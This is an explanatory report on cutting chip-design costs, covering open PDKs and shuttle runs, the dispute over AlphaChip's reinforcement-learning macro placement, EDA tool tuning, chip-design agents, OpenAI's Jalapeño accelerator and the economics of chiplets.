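Free tools are of little use without a PDK, and foundries normally provide one only under a confidentiality agreement. In 2020 Google and the US foundry SkyWater published a PDK for SkyWater's 130 nm process, known as SKY130. Open PDKs followed for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process and for a 130 nm process at IHP, a German research institute. Anyone can now publish a complete layout for these processes, and tool developers can test their software on them.

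Chip designers can split the cost of masks through a shared run, also called a multi-project wafer or shuttle, in which an organiser puts many customers' designs on one mask set. The company Efabless ran such a service on SKY130, with about 40 places per run and up to 10 mm² for each customer's design. At the mask prices given earlier, 40 customers splitting the bill equally would each pay about $56,000 at 28 nm and $1 million at 3 nm. Masks cost far less on processes as old as 130 nm. Tiny Tapeout, a project for students and hobbyists, divides the cost further by packing many small designs onto a single chip.

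Efabless ran out of money and closed in early 2025. Less than a month earlier, its chief executive had promised "a bright future", citing 50 academic customers and 80 commercial designs. *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* reports that the company had apparently not received a grant it was counting on. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reports that the closure left one batch of Tiny Tapeout chips waiting for packaging and another in SkyWater's factory.

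Several services have replaced Efabless. Two people from the company founded ChipFoundry, which bought its patents and technology and restarted the SKY130 runs, but Tiny Tapeout notes that a run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the places. Cadence also offers SKY130 runs, with 40 unpackaged dies per place. Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free shared runs in 2021, founded wafer.space, which uses the 180 nm process. It first charged $7,000 for 1,000 chips, enough for a small product, and Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* gave a starting price of $4,000 for the June 2026 run, or $4 per die. Customers get bare dies and have to arrange most packaging separately, and the process fits only about half as much logic into a given area as SKY130.

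### Why open hardware stays on mature nodes

Open projects use mature nodes partly because the masks are cheap. Older processes also have simpler layout rules, which volunteers and university groups can support, and the details of these processes are worth less to a foundry's competitors. OpenROAD has produced layouts for manufacture at nodes down to 12 nm, but for newer nodes, down to 2 nm, Kahng lists only estimation. A company can use OpenROAD at these newer nodes to compare early versions of a design before paying for commercial tools.

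The need to verify shared blocks limits sharing at every node. Chappell argued that nobody would bet $100 million to $200 million on a block from a university, or even from another company, without knowing its quality. A programmer can fix a bug in a free software library by installing a new version, but a chip company that finds a bug in a shared block may have to buy new masks and wait months. That loss is small enough to risk at 130 nm, but a mask set at 3 nm costs about $40 million, so paying for a tested commercial block is often cheaper.

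DARPA responded with POSH (Posh Open Source Hardware), which ran alongside IDEA and funded both open blocks and ways to check them. Publishing the blocks has proved easier than giving outsiders good evidence that they work. Commercial teams mostly build their tests with a standard method called UVM, which open tools have been slow to support. Antmicro's *Renode and Verilator for Coral NPU* (2026) describes the engineering firm's continuing work on open tools for UVM with Google and other members of an industry alliance.

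RISC-V, an open instruction set, is the main exception. An instruction set is the list of instructions a processor understands, and anyone may build a processor for RISC-V without paying a licence fee. Many companies and universities use it, so they can share compilers, tests and experience with the cores. DARPA had supported it for years before POSH. UC San Diego's *Students Complete 'Arguably Most Complex Chip Ever Created in Academia'* reports that the students who built Celerity credited RISC-V with a critical role in finishing the chip in nine months.

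### What has reached AI accelerators

AI chips have adopted the parts of this work that are easiest to separate from the rest. Nvidia's third CRAFT chip used a RISC-V core as its controller, which takes up little area and does not determine how fast the chip multiplies matrices. Berkeley's Gemmini, which *ReChisel* (2025) lists among the designs written in Chisel, generates AI accelerators of different sizes. Google has published a complete design, Coral NPU, but Google Research's *Coral NPU* describes it as a processor for wearables and other low-power devices.

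Nothing comparable exists for data centres. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *An open hardware TPU on your desk* (2026) found no open hardware version of Google's TPU, so the lab adapted a small simulation of one to a reprogrammable chip. Basilisk has the equivalent of about 11 million transistors, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number on one Blackwell die, and its memory connection carries 124 megabytes a second, compared with 8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's B300. An 800 mm² accelerator die nearly fills the area that a mask can print, so its maker can't share the masks with other designers.

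Generators have better prospects at the leading edge, because they work with commercial tools and suit a chip made of repeated blocks. But they reduce only part of the design cost. IBS estimates that a 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $154 million for verification and $314 million for software. If Nvidia's tenfold saving applied to all of the verification cost, the total would fall by $139 million, or 19 percent, but the software cost would stay the same.

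## Using machine learning and AI agents to design chips

Generators and open tools let engineers reuse their work, but someone still has to arrange each new layout, write the product-specific code and debug it. Chip companies now give parts of this work to machine learning. For several years they have used optimisers, programs that search for a good solution to one narrow task. Agents, which are newer, use a language model to write code, run design tools and decide what to do about the results. The best evidence that AI can speed up the design of a leading-edge chip is Jalapeño, an accelerator for running trained models, which OpenAI says it took from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI's own models helped, but so did an experienced partner, and nobody has published a measurement of how much time AI saved.

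### Placement as a search problem

A chip layout consists mainly of macros and standard cells. Macros are large ready-made blocks, mostly memories, and one section of a chip may have a few hundred of them. Standard cells are small logic gates that fill the space between the macros, and there can be millions. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires are, and therefore how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses. Even with good tools, experts can spend weeks laying out each section.

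*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) treats this job as a task for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The Google team divided the section into a grid, averaging about 30 by 30 cells, and had the program place one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, the state is the layout so far and a description of the circuit and the next macro. An action puts that macro in one of the available grid cells. The reward is zero until the last macro is in place, and then depends on the quality of the whole layout.

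A chip can be laid out in an enormous number of ways. Ariane, an open RISC-V processor core that researchers often use as a test case, has 133 macros. If each can go in any of 900 grid cells, there are 900¹³³, or about 10³⁹³, combinations, though macros overlap in most of them.

A commercial tool can take hours to work out the power and timing of a single layout, and the program needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The team therefore used a quick estimate, called the proxy cost. With the weights that outside researchers later used, partly on the advice of Google engineers, the reward is

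R = −(W + 0.5·D + 0.5·C),

where W is wire length, D is density and C is congestion, each on a normalised scale. To estimate the length of one connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints, then adds the width and the height. For endpoints at (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 11. Density measures how tightly the parts fill the grid cells, and congestion measures how many wires compete for space in the busiest ones. The 2020 version had no density term. It simply barred the program from grid cells that were too full.

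AlphaChip, as Google now calls the system, uses a neural network to assign a probability to each available grid cell, then picks positions according to those probabilities until all the macros are placed. A simpler method then adds the standard cells, grouped into a few thousand clusters, by treating each connection as a spring that pulls two parts together. After calculating the proxy cost, the program adjusts the network to make the choices that led to better layouts more likely.

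Google's engineers first train the network on other circuits so that it doesn't have to learn each new one from scratch. For the published results, this pre-training covered 20 sections of TPUs and took 48 hours, and the network then needed less than six hours for a new section. On Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to the pre-trained network's six-hour result.

The usual alternative is simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that can use the same proxy cost but learns nothing from earlier chips. It starts with a layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and some that raise it, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck. The chance of accepting a worse layout falls as the search goes on.

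### The dispute over AlphaChip

The Google team published its method in *Nature* in June 2021 and stated that it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans" in under six hours. By then Google had used ten AlphaChip layouts in one TPU. Other researchers could not repeat the main experiments because Google kept its TPU circuits secret and left some essential code out of its 2022 public release.

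Also in 2022, a second group at Google, which included Igor Markov, wrote that well-built simulated annealing gave better results. A Google committee decided that the group's data did not support its conclusions, and the paper was never published. In February 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, released its own test and was also critical. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combined the two studies and concluded that Google's method performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. *Nature* opened an investigation in September 2023. An outside expert retracted a commentary in the journal that had praised Google's work, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

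*Nature* finished its investigation in April 2024 and upheld the paper, then published an addendum in September. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) later listed faults in the San Diego test. It said the San Diego team had done no pre-training, collected experience with 26 parallel processes instead of 512, used half as many GPUs, stopped training too early and tested on 45 nm and 12 nm circuits, while Google designs for 7 nm and below. In the same month as that paper, Markov published a peer-reviewed version of his critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, and told reporters that Google had addressed none of the major concerns. Google did not provide benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

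Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention. They pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that Andrew Kahng, the senior researcher in San Diego, had led the work on RePlAce, one of the programs Google said it had beaten.

The San Diego team has since answered most of the objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the latest version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), passed peer review and appeared in late 2025. This time the team started from the pre-trained network that Google had released, ran 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7 nm circuits. The table gives the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, on an academic 7 nm process. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive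 too late, so lower is better.

| Method | Wire length | Timing shortfall | Run time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours | 8 GPUs, 576 CPU threads |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours | 80 CPU threads |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes | 8 CPU threads |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours | not applicable |

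AlphaChip's result on BlackParrot is one of its weaker ones. AlphaChip had a smaller timing shortfall than annealing in more than half of nine tests, but annealing gave shorter wires in seven. The commercial tool gave the shortest wires in eight. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on larger designs.

Pre-training also helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout in about the same time as a pre-trained one. But on a version of Ariane four times as large, only the pre-trained networks learned anything useful, which supports part of Google's argument.

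The proxy cost is a likely cause of the poor results. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip's layout scored better on the proxy than the human layout (0.91 against 1.19, where lower is better), but the human layout ended up with 27 percent less wire and a quarter of the timing shortfall. When Cheng and colleagues compared 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, they found a moderate correlation between the proxy and final wire length (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and almost none between the proxy and timing (0.05 to 0.09). *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from expert layouts, because experts also consider things such as power delivery that simple formulas miss.

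The extra computing matters much less. At cloud prices, running AlphaChip on a 45 nm version of BlackParrot cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. Both are trivial next to the price of a mask set, and a company would pay the difference for a better layout.

Google's own evidence is harder to check. In a blind internal test in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties, but the vendors' licences forbid Google to publish the comparison in detail. Google then used 15 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5p, 25 in the TPU generation called Trillium and 7 in its Axion processor, and it has little reason to put bad layouts in products worth billions of dollars. AlphaChip is therefore probably useful inside Google, where engineers can train it on many similar circuits. There is no public evidence that it beats the best alternatives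 elsewhere, and as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results.

### Automatic tuning of design tools

Another kind of optimiser leaves the layout to ordinary EDA tools and searches for the best settings for them. These settings control, for example, how tightly a layout program packs cells or how far it favours timing over power. The optimiser runs the tool with one combination of settings, records the result and uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. Unlike AlphaChip, it can learn from the tool's own figures for power and timing, so it does not need a rough proxy. Synopsys and Cadence sell such programs.

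Trying many runs helps partly because layout tools are unpredictable, and an engineer who tries only one version of a design may get a bad result. Cheng and colleagues ran annealing on five versions of Ariane that differed only in how a program had grouped the standard cells. The slowest signal arrived about 100 picoseconds late in four versions and 398 picoseconds late in the fifth, on a chip with a clock period of 900 picoseconds.

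The OpenROAD search described earlier, with its 370 trials, remains the clearest public measurement. Its baseline was the default settings, which an experienced engineer would have improved anyway, so the real saving is smaller than the reported one. The search is also slow or expensive for large designs. If each run took 12 hours, 370 runs one after another would take half a year, and running them in parallel with commercial tools would require many licences. The evidence for commercial AI tools is mostly praise from customers. In a press release by Synopsys (2026), an AMD executive said that the vendor's AI tools, including those based on reinforcement learning, shortened design time, but gave no figure.

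### How a chip-design agent works

Optimisers need a task with a fixed set of choices and a number to improve, but most design work isn't like that. An engineer reads a specification, writes code, runs it, and works out why it fails. An agent built on a language model can attempt this whole loop.

Suppose an agent has to design a buffer that holds up to eight items and releases them in the order they arrived. It reads the specification, writes the RTL and writes a test that fills the buffer. The simulator shows that the "full" signal stays off after the eighth item. The agent traces the signal back through the code to two counters, one for the next place to write and one for the next place to read. With only three bits each, both counters point to the same place after eight items, as they do when the buffer is empty. The agent adds a fourth bit to each counter and reruns all the tests.

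Next, the agent runs synthesis. The synthesis report lists a path that takes 0.25 nanoseconds when the clock allows only 0.2. The agent splits the calculation over two clock cycles, but the result now arrives one cycle later, so other parts of the design may need changes and the agent has to test everything again. It may have to revise the RTL again after layout.

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists many agents that researchers have built for separate parts of chip design. VerilogCoder plans the code as a graph of smaller tasks and traces wrong signals back through the structure of the program. Sangam writes assertions, which are statements about a circuit's behaviour that a tool can check. Saarthi works on formal verification, in which software proves that a property holds for every possible input.

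An agent can easily misjudge its own success. If it misunderstands the specification and writes both the circuit and the tests, both may contain the same mistake, and every test will pass. Coverage, the usual measure of progress, counts the situations the tests have produced, even if the tests expect the wrong answers. People or independent reference models therefore still have to supply some of the expected results.

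Benchmarks have similar limits. Nvidia's CVDP, for example, gives a model a specification, or RTL with a gap or a bug, and tests many of the answers in a simulator. A correct answer shows that the model can write working RTL for a fairly small, clearly described problem, but the circuit may still be too large or too slow for a product. Such tests also leave out most of the work on an accelerator, including choosing the architecture, getting hundreds of blocks to work together, laying out the chip and checking the finished silicon. Layout remains hard for language models, as the *OpenLayout* results showed.

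### Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a better test because it is a large, working chip made on a leading-edge process. OpenAI designed it for inference (running a trained model), and TSMC makes it on N3P, a 3 nm process. OpenAI (2026) announced it with Broadcom in June and described the nine months from initial design to tape-out as probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months because they start with the first hires. Both figures exclude the time after tape-out.

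| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts to hire the team |
| About February 2025 | Initial design begins, counting back nine months from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing real chips |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results, with a revised version already in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans a small first deployment |
| 2027 | Production grows, with most of the output late in the year |

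One line of OpenAI's announcement describes the nine months as "from design to production". Volume production will actually come about two years after tape-out.

OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore different versions of the circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking them. The only hardware figures it has given are for area. AI assistance made the matrix engines, which do most of the arithmetic, 10 percent smaller, and the vector units, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, 8 percent smaller. OpenAI also reported better timing and power for these blocks, but did not fully describe the operating conditions. If the two kinds of unit filled half the die, the area savings would free 4 to 5 percent of it. That is useful on a die close to the maximum printable size, but much smaller than the gain from a new process node.

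Broadcom did much of the remaining work. It handled the silicon implementation, which turns a design into something a foundry can make, and supplied the networking technology. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Because OpenAI relied on these companies, its 16-month schedule doesn't show what a small team with AI agents could do alone.

There is also no similar project without AI to compare Jalapeño with. Research teams finished Celerity in nine months and Nvidia's third CRAFT chip in six, before language models could help, but both chips were much simpler than Jalapeño and never had to become products. Shan and colleagues take Jalapeño's schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit large spending, practical design decisions and a very strong team. AI probably saved OpenAI some time, but the published evidence is not enough to tell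 whether it saved weeks or many months.

The chip performs well. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three open-weight language models. OpenAI divided each chip's peak throughput by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The last column of the table multiplies these results by rated power to compare peak throughput per chip.

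| Model | Compared with | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Jalapeño's advantage per watt | Throughput per chip relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× | 0.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× | 0.8× |

Jalapeño did more work per watt than the Nvidia GPUs in all three tests, but less per chip in two of them. It is at a disadvantage in the per-chip comparison because it has one large compute die, while each Nvidia GPU has two. Its delay from request to finished answer was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower.

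Part of the advantage comes from newer manufacturing. Nvidia made the GB200 and GB300 GPUs on a 5 nm-class process. By TSMC's figures, moving the same logic from 5 nm to 3 nm cuts its power by over 30 percent, so the process alone could allow about 1.4 times as much work per watt in the logic. Jalapeño also uses HBM4, a newer generation of memory. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison, since it has the same memory and a 3 nm compute die of similar size. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public Rubin results from July 2026, at almost the same cost per token. Jalapeño's results did not use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The Rubin results did, and the technique can cut the cost per token by a factor of three to five.

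The tests have gaps, though. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis watched the benchmark runs in the laboratory but did not run its full set of tests. The runs used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to optimise for than the long sequences of steps that agents produce. The Rubin results also came from early hardware with immature software. Jalapeño's efficiency is good evidence for OpenAI's architecture, which keeps data close to the cores that use it. But people chose that architecture, and there is no measurement of how much AI improved it.

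AI's contribution is clearest in software. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip, and a new accelerator needs many. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three models in the table running fast within two months, although none was in the original plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in under two weeks. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* still describes the young software as a weak point, and notes that the chip depends on Codex to find good ways of fetching data before the cores need it.

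Jalapeño also can't replace all of OpenAI's chip purchases. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI designed it only for inference, so the company remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others for training. OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip to other companies.

### New agents and fully automatic designs

Most companies that want help from AI will get it through their EDA vendor. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all offered agents by September 2026. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the three vendors define "autonomous" differently and that all their agents rely on older tools. Relying on those tools makes sense because a language model can suggest a fix for a timing error, but a timing tool has to confirm that it works.

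In June, Cadence announced a "fully autonomous" virtual engineer that runs simulations automatically with the help of Nvidia's open Nemotron models, according to Evertiq's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design* (2026). In July, Synopsys (2026) described a verification agent developed with Nvidia. A central agent uses the specification, the design and the existing tests to split a goal into tasks. It assigns these to specialised agents and tools, examines the results and continues until the tests cover enough of the design. In September, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven agents that can work with a customer's own models and data. It plans to make Autopilot generally available at the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). In October, Uko's *OpenAI and Synopsys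 partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026) reported that Synopsys and OpenAI are building a model that will operate EDA tools.

Measured results are scarce. Synopsys (2026) reported that an automatic debugging workflow, developed with Microsoft and used by AMD, shortened the debugging cycle by up to 40 percent in initial tests. If verification takes 70 percent of the design effort, the high figure given earlier, and half of verification is debugging, even a 40 percent saving in debugging effort would reduce the total by only 14 percent. Synopsys reported a saving in elapsed time, so the saving in engineers' work may be smaller.

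Start-ups make bolder claims. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor.io says its agent designed a complete RISC-V processor core in 12 hours, from specification to layout file. This is impressive because the agent handled every stage without a separate automation system for each. But processor cores are small and very well documented, with many open examples to learn from, and a layout file doesn't show that the manufactured chip would work.

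Architect Labs has gone further in one respect, since its design runs on real hardware, a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA. In under two weeks, its AI system produced Redwood Nano, a small accelerator for the type of neural network used in language models, including the RTL, tests, drivers and kernels. Running the design on an FPGA shows whether the logic and software work together, but it doesn't test the layout, power or clock speed of a custom chip. R&D World's *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* reports the company's claim that its design beats that Nvidia product, a small computer for robots and other devices. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

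Architect Labs wants customers to bring a workload and receive a chip without employing chip designers, much as foundries let companies sell chips without owning factories. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that its investors include Jeff Dean, one of AlphaChip's developers. The $24 million is less than the $30 million Taalas spent on its unusually cheap 7 nm-class product, and far less than the cost of a leading-edge general-purpose accelerator. The company will need to show that its agents can reduce that cost, or raise much more money, before it can offer such an accelerator.

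### Which costs agents can reduce

Agents can cut costs most in software and verification, which together make up $468 million of the $725 million that IBS estimates it costs to design a 2 nm chip. If agents halved both, the total would fall by about a third, to $491 million. Kernels are well suited to agents because an agent can run each version, check the answer and measure the speed within minutes. Verification also gives quick feedback, but errors are more expensive because a missed bug can end up in silicon. Agents can also save work on RTL and layout, although engineers still have to decide what the chip should do.

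Agents cannot make a mask set cheaper, so masks would take up more of a start-up's budget as other costs fell. If a 7 nm project cost $60 million, including $10 million for masks, and agents halved everything else, the total would fall to $35 million and the masks' share would rise from 17 to 29 percent. A second mask set after a serious bug would add $10 million, canceling two-fifths of the saving. Better verification could reduce the number of sets a company has to buy. Even OpenAI, with its money and models, soon sent a second version of Jalapeño to the factory. That version should deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt.

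Licensed blocks will probably be hard to replace as well. An agent may be able to write a simple controller that a company would otherwise license. High-speed connections to memory and other chips are harder because they depend on the electrical behaviour of a particular process, and customers pay mainly for proof that a block has worked in silicon. Unless vendors change how they charge for licences, spending on EDA tools could rise, since agents run simulations and layout jobs far more often than people do.

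Manufacturing and testing also limit how much time agents can save. A foundry needs months to process the wafers, and engineers must then measure power, heat and reliability on real chips. Jalapeño will take about three and a half years from the first hires to the bulk of production. If agents had cut the design phase from nine months to three, OpenAI would still have needed about three years.

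## Splitting a chip into chiplets made on different nodes

A chiplet is a small die designed to work with others in one package. Chipmakers split large chips into chiplets because small dies have better yields, one chiplet can go into many products, and circuits that gain little from a newer process can stay on an older one. AMD estimated that building a 32-core processor from four dies cut its cost by about 41 percent. But splitting adds interfaces, assembly steps and often extra mask sets, so it can raise the cost of a chip that is small or sells in low volumes. Companies that sell few chips would gain most from buying finished chiplets, but as of 2026 they can buy almost none except memory.

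### Why small dies cost less

*Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) uses a density of 0.13 defects per cm² for an early 7 nm process. At that density, the yield formula given earlier gives exp(−0.0013 × 800), or 35 percent, for a chip made as a single 800 mm² die. If the designers divide the chip into four 200 mm² dies, 77 percent of those work. The manufacturer has to process about 2,260 mm² of silicon for each good large die, but only about 1,040 mm² for four good small ones.

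This saving depends on testing the dies before assembly. The chance that four untested small dies all work is 0.77⁴, or 35 percent, the same as the yield of the large die. Splitting helps because the manufacturer can find and discard a bad 200 mm² die without losing the other 600 mm².

Chiplets also need extra circuits to communicate with each other, which Feng and Ma assume take up 10 percent of the area. The table below therefore uses small dies of 220 mm². It uses the $17,000 price of a 5 nm-class wafer from the earlier cost example and three defect densities. The lowest matches Epoch AI's 60 percent yield for large Blackwell dies, and the highest comes from the example of Huawei's phone chip.

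| Defects per cm² | One 800 mm² die: yield, cost | Four 220 mm² dies: yield, cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 60%, $443 | 87%, $336 | $107 |
| 0.13 | 35%, $752 | 75%, $389 | $363 |
| 0.26 | 12%, $2,126 | 56%, $518 | $1,608 |

Splitting therefore helps most when a manufacturer's process still has many defects, as SMIC's does. The real savings are smaller than these because companies also sell large dies with the faulty blocks switched off.

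AMD's figures fit this arithmetic. The Next Platform quotes AMD engineers who compared the first EPYC server processor, which had four dies of 213 mm² on a 14 nm process, with a hypothetical single die of 777 mm². The four dies used about 10 percent more silicon but cost 0.59 times as much. The yield formula gives the same ratio at about 0.11 defects per cm², if packaging is left out.

### Reusing designs and mixing nodes

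All four dies in that processor had the same design, so AMD had to design and verify only one. It could also leave out some dies to make cheaper models. Feng and Ma modelled a 7 nm chiplet used in three products, which contain one, two and four copies, and assumed sales of 500,000 of each product. Reusing the chiplet cut the chip-design cost of the four-chiplet product by nearly three quarters compared with designing a separate chip for every product.

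AMD's next generation also mixed nodes. According to Tech Design Forum's *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors*, AMD's Sam Naffziger said processor cores filled only 56 percent of the existing EPYC die. Memory and input/output (I/O) controllers took up the rest, and much of that circuitry is analog, which 7 nm does little to improve. An analog circuit that drives a signal out of the package cannot shrink much, because the voltages and currents it has to handle do not fall on smaller nodes. AMD therefore put the cores on 7 nm dies and the memory and I/O controllers on a separate 14 nm die.

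AMD has kept this arrangement since. TechInsights' *AMD EPYC 9654 100-000000789 Genoa Server TSMC N6 FinFET Process Digital Floorplan* describes a 96-core processor from 2022 with twelve 5 nm compute dies and one 6 nm I/O die. AMD (2026) lists 2 nm and 6 nm for its newest server processor, Venice, so the compute dies have probably moved to 2 nm while the I/O die has stayed at 6 nm.

Chiplets save less on processors with fewer cores, according to Notebookcheck's *AMD says chiplet design can cut costs by more than half*. It reports that a single 7 nm die with 16 cores would have cost AMD more than twice as much as the multi-die version. Feng and Ma modelled AMD's processors and found similar savings on the dies, but noted that AMD's comparison omitted packaging, which made up 30 percent of the cost of the 16-core version in their model.

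### When splitting loses

Each die attached to a package can fail to connect properly. If each attachment works 99 percent of the time, all four chiplets connect properly in 96 percent of packages. A failure can ruin everything else in the package, including the memory. For a package that costs $6,400 to make, like Nvidia's B200, three extra attachments at 99 percent would add about $200 in expected losses, more than the $107 that splitting saves at the lowest defect density in the table. At 99.9 percent, they would add $19. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) cites a TSMC report of bonding yields near 100 percent. The paper estimates that packaging a 60-chiplet accelerator costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single die if bonding yield is 99 percent, and 1.28 times as much if bonding is almost perfect.

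Feng and Ma's model adds up the costs of the raw dies, the defective dies, the package, the defective packages and the good dies lost in failed assemblies. It assumes that defects cluster, which makes large dies yield somewhat better than the exponential formula predicts. It also assumes that all chiplets on the same node use the same type of interface, and it leaves out differences in performance and power.

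In this model, defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² die at 5 nm, so splitting it saves money. At 14 nm, better yield saves up to 35 percent, but interfaces and packaging make up more than 25 percent of the cost on an ordinary package and more than 50 percent on a silicon interposer. Feng and Ma conclude that interposers save money only with advanced nodes. Going from three chiplets to five saves less than another 10 percent even at 5 nm, so two or three are usually enough.

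Whether splitting a chip saves money also depends on production volume. For an 800 mm² system at 5 nm, two chiplets become cheaper than one die only at about two million units, because each new chiplet needs its own masks and physical design. Two identical chiplets would share those costs and become cheaper at a lower volume. Splitting a small chip is even harder to justify. *Monad* (2023) compared splitting a large AI accelerator, Google's TPU, with splitting a small one, Berkeley's Gemmini. Splitting the small one saved almost nothing on silicon but still added the cost of bonding.

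### Testing dies before assembly

A known good die is one that has passed enough tests to go into a package. According to McLellan (2018), in *ERI*, this testing matters more when a package holds many dies, because one bad die among ten wastes nine good dies as well as the package. In an ordinary package with one die, a bad die wastes only the package.

Tests sometimes miss defects. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models this by giving each test a fixed probability of being right. If 77 percent of dies work and the test is right 95 percent of the time, it passes 73.15 percent of all dies correctly and 1.15 percent by mistake. About 1.5 percent of the dies that pass are therefore bad, so about 6 percent of four-die packages and about 14 percent of ten-die packages would contain a bad die. With a test that is right 99 percent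 of the time, the four-die figure falls to about 1.2 percent.

Chiplets are also harder to test than complete chips. *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration* (Black, 2021), an AMD presentation, lists difficulties including contacts that are too few or too small for test probes, limited power during the test, and functions, such as the clock, that may be on another die. Working dies can differ in speed, and a slow one may hold back the rest of the package. Designers therefore build test circuits into the chiplets and their interfaces and add spare connections that can replace faulty ones.

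### The energy of moving a bit

Moving data between dies takes more energy than moving it within one. DARPA worked on this problem in CHIPS (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies), a four-year programme that began in August 2017 and is separate from the 2022 US law of the same name. The military buys too few chips to spread a large design cost across. McLellan of Cadence, a main contractor, wrote that chiplets were expected to cost as much as 70 percent less than a comparable single-die design. Bill Chappell of DARPA told IEEE Spectrum that a small team could design the 10 percent of a chip that contained its new idea and take the rest from others. He thought this would work in many cases if moving a bit between chiplets took less than 1 picojoule.

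Ordinary high-speed links, called SerDes, combine many signals onto a few very fast wires and separate them again at the other end, which takes energy and time. Intel's AIB, which CHIPS chose as its standard interface, uses many slower wires side by side. Shumarayev's *Heterogeneous Integration Enables Next Generation Systems* reports Intel's figures for AIB as 1 picojoule per bit and 3 nanoseconds of delay, compared with 16 picojoules and 37 nanoseconds for a typical SerDes link. Intel made AIB available royalty-free in 2018, and a University of Michigan team used it for a neural-network chiplet.

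The main standard for links between chiplets today is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe). The table compares how much power and what length of die edge each link would need to carry 8 terabytes a second, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The UCIe figures come from *UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025) and are design targets for the fastest version, not measurements of finished chips.

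| Link | Energy per bit | Power for 8 TB/s | Die edge for 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical SerDes | 16 pJ | 1,024 W | 667 mm |
| Intel's AIB | 1 pJ | 64 W | 104 mm |
| UCIe 3.0, ordinary package | 0.75 pJ | 48 W | 22 mm |
| UCIe 3.0, advanced package | 0.5 pJ | 32 W | 3 mm |

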